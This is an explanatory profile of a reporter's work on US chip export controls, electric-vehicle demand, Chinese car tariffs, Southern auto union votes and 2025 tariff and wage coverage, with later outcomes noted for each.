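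In the same story, Raimondo said US technology exports to Russia had fallen by nearly 70%. Patterson said US shipments of goods under the new rules were down 85% by number and 97% by value from the same period of 2021. These figures show that American companies had largely stopped selling the restricted goods directly to Russia, but they don't measure how many chips Russia was getting from elsewhere. China had supplied about 70% of Russia's imported computers and smartphones in 2020, according to the story that Stars and Stripes reprinted.

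The appliance story can also be read less encouragingly, because the US had not designed its ban to block consumer electronics. If the chips in household goods worked in weapons, Russia still had a source of them. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, quoted Raimondo's remark two years later and made much the same point, that many of the chips in common appliances were good enough for cruise missiles and tanks. Military-grade chips tolerate more heat, but Russia was protecting ordinary ones with heat sinks and thick insulation.

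### Advanced chips for China

Whalen's next confirmed stories on export controls concerned the chips used in supercomputers and artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models on large numbers of these chips, so restricting their sale can limit a country's AI development. In September 2022 it emerged that the US had told the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes this as a partial disclosure of a policy the government announced in full on 7 October.

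Nakashima and Whalen (2022) reported much of that policy on 3 October, four days before it was made public. Several people briefed on the plan, who spoke anonymously because it was not yet public, said the US would extend the foreign direct product rule to sales of advanced computing chips to any Chinese buyer. The administration also wanted to keep American chip-making tools from Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC, which makes processors, and YMTC, which makes memory chips.

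Officials justified the plan by saying that advanced computers could help China develop nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Eric Sayers, a national security consultant, told the Post that the aim was also "to degrade their ability to try to catch up with us".

The report was accurate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced computing chips and items for Chinese supercomputers. The story was not exclusive, as Google News lists a New York Times article on the same plan from the same day. Officials may have briefed several newspapers.

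Two weeks later, *Western Suppliers Cut Ties with Chinese Chipmakers as U.S. Curbs Bite* (Whalen, 2022) described the first effects. The new rules barred "U.S. persons", including American citizens and green-card holders working for foreign companies, from helping China make advanced chips without a licence. ASML, the maker of the lithography machines, told its US staff to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China while it worked out which factories the rules affected. Whalen quoted the internal letter, which a company spokesman confirmed. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, expected to lose about $400 million in fourth-quarter sales.

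The breakdown in Malta shows why the ban on servicing mattered, because a fab cannot keep its lithography machines running for long without the manufacturer's help. Martijn Rasser, of the Center for a New American Security, told Whalen that the rule on US persons would not only freeze China's abilities but lead to "a degradation over time". Lawyers were more cautious about the immediate disruption. They said companies often suspend all exports after new restrictions and resume some once they understand the rules. ASML's forecast lent them some support. On 19 October the company told investors that it expected the direct effect on its 2023 shipments to be limited.

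Rasser's prediction that China's chipmaking abilities would decline has not held up well. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, one of the companies the US had been trying to hold back. The controls may still have made such chips slower and more expensive to produce.

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave Whalen a different warning. If China could not make the best chips, he said, it might make many more simple ones, drive down prices and leave Western buyers dependent on Chinese suppliers. The US government came to share this concern, and in December 2024 it opened a trade investigation into China's production of older types of chip.

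## What has she reported on cars, factory work and the American economy?

Seven of the 11 Post articles that Prowly lists for Whalen from 2024 are about the car industry. They cover weak demand for electric vehicles (EVs), competition from China and union drives at factories in the South. Her other articles that year include the Arizona and Intel stories and one about a protest camp at the University of Southern California, well outside her usual beat. Prowly does not show whether colleagues shared any of the bylines.

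### Weak demand for electric cars

Whalen very probably wrote the Washington Post's *Tesla price cuts show EV market faces challenges* (2024), which survives as an unsigned copy on a blog. The evidence is a Prowly listing under another headline, "Car shoppers aren't electrified by electric vehicles", with a summary that matches the text almost word for word.

The story begins at the Pittsburgh auto show in February 2024, where many visitors liked electric cars but did not want to buy one yet. Joe Pegher had enjoyed test-driving them but had recently bought another petrol truck because he thought there were too few places to charge. A man from Weirton, West Virginia, doubted that an EV could handle the hills there, and another visitor worried about freezing weather.

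Mark Jacobson, an engineering professor at Stanford University, told the Post that the worry about hills was unfounded, and that his own EV climbed San Francisco's steep streets more easily than any petrol car he had driven. He agreed that cold weather could cut an EV's range by up to about 20%, but said it reduced the range of petrol cars too.

Pegher's worry about charging was better founded. The US had about 35,000 public fast-charging ports, about two-thirds of them Tesla's. In late 2021 the federal government had committed $7.5 billion over five years to building more chargers, but the first stations were only beginning to open. Companies first had to get permits, buy the equipment and arrange a power supply with the local utility.

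The visitors' caution is less obvious in the sales figures. Americans bought 1.1 million fully electric vehicles in 2023, 49% more than the year before. The evidence of a slowdown came mostly from companies' actions. The average price of an EV had fallen 10.8% in a year, to $55,353, and the car-rental company Hertz was selling about 20,000 EVs, a third of its electric fleet. Mercedes-Benz had delayed its electrification goals by up to five years. Price cuts can also come from competition, though, as when Ford cut the price of its electric Mustang to compete with Tesla's Model Y.

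EV sales in California fell by 10% between the third and fourth quarters of 2023, but EVs' share of new registrations for the whole year rose from 16.4% to 21.4%.

Dealers told the Post that hesitant buyers were turning to plug-in hybrids, which can drive a limited distance on electricity and also have a petrol engine. Sales rose by 60% in 2023, faster than for any other type of light vehicle, but only to 293,558. They grew by about 110,000, compared with about 360,000 for fully electric vehicles. General Motors was nevertheless rushing to add plug-in hybrids to its range.

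The story's caution has proved more accurate than the forecast it reported. Analysts expected fully electric vehicles to reach a double-digit share of new-car sales in 2024, but their share ended the year at about 8%. According to ABC News' *Electric vehicle sales are plummeting. Will they soon become too niche?* (2026), it reached a record of nearly 12% in September 2025, the month a $7,500 federal tax credit expired. By January 2026 it had fallen to 6%. Many buyers had probably rushed to claim the credit, so the September figure exaggerates normal demand. Still, the size of the drop suggests price mattered a great deal, even though the visitors in Pittsburgh talked more about charging.

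Hybrids have done much better, with sales up 80% since 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump tanked EV sales, but car shoppers have found another way* (2026). This supports Whalen's broader point that many drivers wanted to save fuel without giving up a petrol engine. It is weaker evidence about plug-in hybrids, because most hybrids sold in the US do not plug in.

### Keeping Chinese cars out

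Whalen reported on the Biden administration's investigation into whether Chinese-made vehicles were a security risk. The Commerce Department, which also ran the chip export controls, announced the investigation in February 2024. Few Americans could buy a Chinese electric car that year, and the administration wanted to keep it that way. Modern cars carry cameras, sensors and software, and officials worried about where the data might go and who might control the vehicles.

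In May the administration quadrupled the tariff on Chinese EVs to 100% and put new tariffs on Chinese batteries, solar cells and computer chips, Lynch and Joselow reported for the Post in *Biden hits Chinese EVs with tariffs topping 100 percent as election looms*. Whalen contributed a guide to the Chinese cars. The Bulletin, an Oregon newspaper, reprinted it without a byline as *China makes some of the hottest new EVs* (2024), but Prowly lists it among her articles.

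| Car | Maker | Market | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagull | BYD | China | From about $10,000 |
| Seagull | BYD | Latin America | About double the Chinese price |
| Seagull | BYD | Europe (planned) | Under $21,700 |
| Neta V | Neta | Thailand, Indonesia and elsewhere | $15,000 to $20,000 |
| MG4 | SAIC | Europe | From $31,000 at launch |
| Atto 3, one version | BYD | Germany | About $41,300 |
| EX30 | Volvo, owned by Geely | Britain | From $42,000 |
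| Polestar 2 | Polestar | United States | From about $50,000 |

BYD charged far more for its cars abroad than at home. The Atto 3 cost more than twice as much in Germany as in China, even after price cuts. Shipping and local taxes explain some of the difference, but BYD probably also had room to lower its foreign prices.

Even a 100% tariff might not have kept the cheapest Chinese cars out. If BYD had imported a Seagull at a declared value of $10,000, the tariff would have brought its cost to about $20,000. Shipping, changes to meet American safety rules and a dealer's margin would have added more, but the total could still have been far below $55,353, the average price of an EV in the US. Chinese companies were also considering factories in Mexico, which could have given them another route into the American market.

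The security investigation led to a stricter barrier in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule banning Chinese-controlled companies from selling internet-connected cars in the US, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban applies whatever the car costs and even if the company builds it in America.

### Union votes in Tennessee and Alabama

Four of the seven car stories on Prowly's list are about the United Auto Workers (UAW). In late 2023, the union won raises of 25% over four and a half years for its workers at the big Detroit companies. It then tried to recruit at foreign-owned factories in the South, where it had been failing for decades. Workers at Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, had narrowly rejected the union in 2014 and again in 2019.

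Whalen reported on Volkswagen workers' petition for a third union vote and on a similar request from Mercedes workers in Alabama. To get a vote, a union normally needs signatures from at least 30% of the workers it wants to represent. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, then holds a secret ballot, and the union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast.

In its summary of the petition story, the Post said Volkswagen's plant could become "the first big auto factory in the South to unionize". General Motors already had unionised factories in Tennessee and Texas. In a later summary, the Post said more accurately that Chattanooga could be "one of the first". A union there would be unusual because the plant's owner was foreign.

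Just before the Volkswagen vote, Whalen reported that the governors of six Southern states, including Tennessee and Alabama, had warned workers they would risk their jobs by joining the UAW. The Volkswagen workers voted for the union anyway, by 2,628 to 985, according to Hsu's *Volkswagen workers vote yes to unionizing* (2024). A month later the Mercedes workers voted against it by 2,642 to 2,045, according to American University's *UAW Defeat at Mercedes’ Alabama Plants Underscores Challenges for Organized Labor* (2024).

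Both states' governors signed the warning, so it cannot by itself explain why the two factories voted differently. It may still have persuaded some workers, particularly in Alabama, where the result was closer. The companies also behaved differently. Volkswagen said it was neutral, while managers at Mercedes argued against the union.

Winning the vote only gave the Volkswagen workers the right to negotiate together. It took them nearly two years to get a contract, which included 20% raises and lower health-care costs, according to Axios' *Volkswagen workers' victory represents rare union breakthrough for South* (2026). They ratified it on 19 February 2026. Michigan Public's *In a historic vote, Tennessee Volkswagen workers get their first union contract* (2026) reports that the contract also included job protections. These at least partly addressed the risk the governors had warned about.

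### Back at the Journal

Whalen returned to the Journal between May 2024 and August 2025. Her last known story for the Post is the guide to Chinese cars, which The Bulletin published on 20 May 2024. By August 2025 she was sharing the Journal's stories online as its economics reporter. Neither newspaper is known to have announced the move. In 2025 she gave an interview about car tariffs to Apple News Today, a daily news podcast, but which newspaper she represented is unconfirmed.

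Tariffs were among her first subjects in the new job. In August 2025, six months after President Trump began raising them, Whalen reported that companies were still unsure how to price their goods. An importer has to pay the tariff, but it can try to recover the money by charging customers more or getting a discount from its supplier. Otherwise it makes less profit. Raising prices makes sense if the tariff is permanent, but a company that raises them may lose customers if the government soon removes the tariff and competitors have kept their prices down.

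Companies had good reason to be unsure, because the new tariff on most Chinese goods rose from 10% in February to 145% in April, then dropped to 30% in May. A company that set a price when it ordered a product might find that the price no longer covered the cost by the time the product arrived.

Consumer prices still rose less in 2025 than many economists had expected. Importers had stocked up before the tariffs took effect, and many companies accepted lower profits for a while. The government also exempted a large share of goods from Canada and Mexico. Some of the price increases were probably only delayed, because stockpiles run out, though exemptions can keep prices down for as long as they last. Annual inflation rose from 2.3% in April to 2.9% in August.

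In September, Whalen reported on the widening gap between high and low earners. Wages for the top third had grown by 3.6% in the year to August, compared with 0.9% for the bottom third. With inflation at 2.9%, the top third could buy slightly more with their pay than a year earlier, while the bottom third could buy about 2% less. This reversed the pattern just after the pandemic, when a shortage of workers gave the lowest-paid the fastest raises.

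The figures are good evidence that the gap in pay was growing, but they do not show why. Tariffs might have made it worse by raising the price of goods, on which poorer households spend more of their income, but higher prices would affect what their wages could buy, not the wages themselves. Growth rates for whole groups also don't show what happened to individuals, some of whom moved from one third to another during the year.

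Whalen discussed the economy with two other Journal economics reporters, Justin Lahart and Rachel Wolfe, on the newspaper's daily podcast. The episode, The Wall Street Journal's *It's Almost 2026. How's the Economy?* (2025), covered rising unemployment, the effect of tariffs on trade and the booming stock market. It came out on 19 December 2025 and is the latest dated evidence that she was a Journal economics reporter. No story from 2026 is confirmed to carry her byline.

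Whalen is not known to have written a story about AI's effects on jobs or investment, or to have stated her own view on AI.
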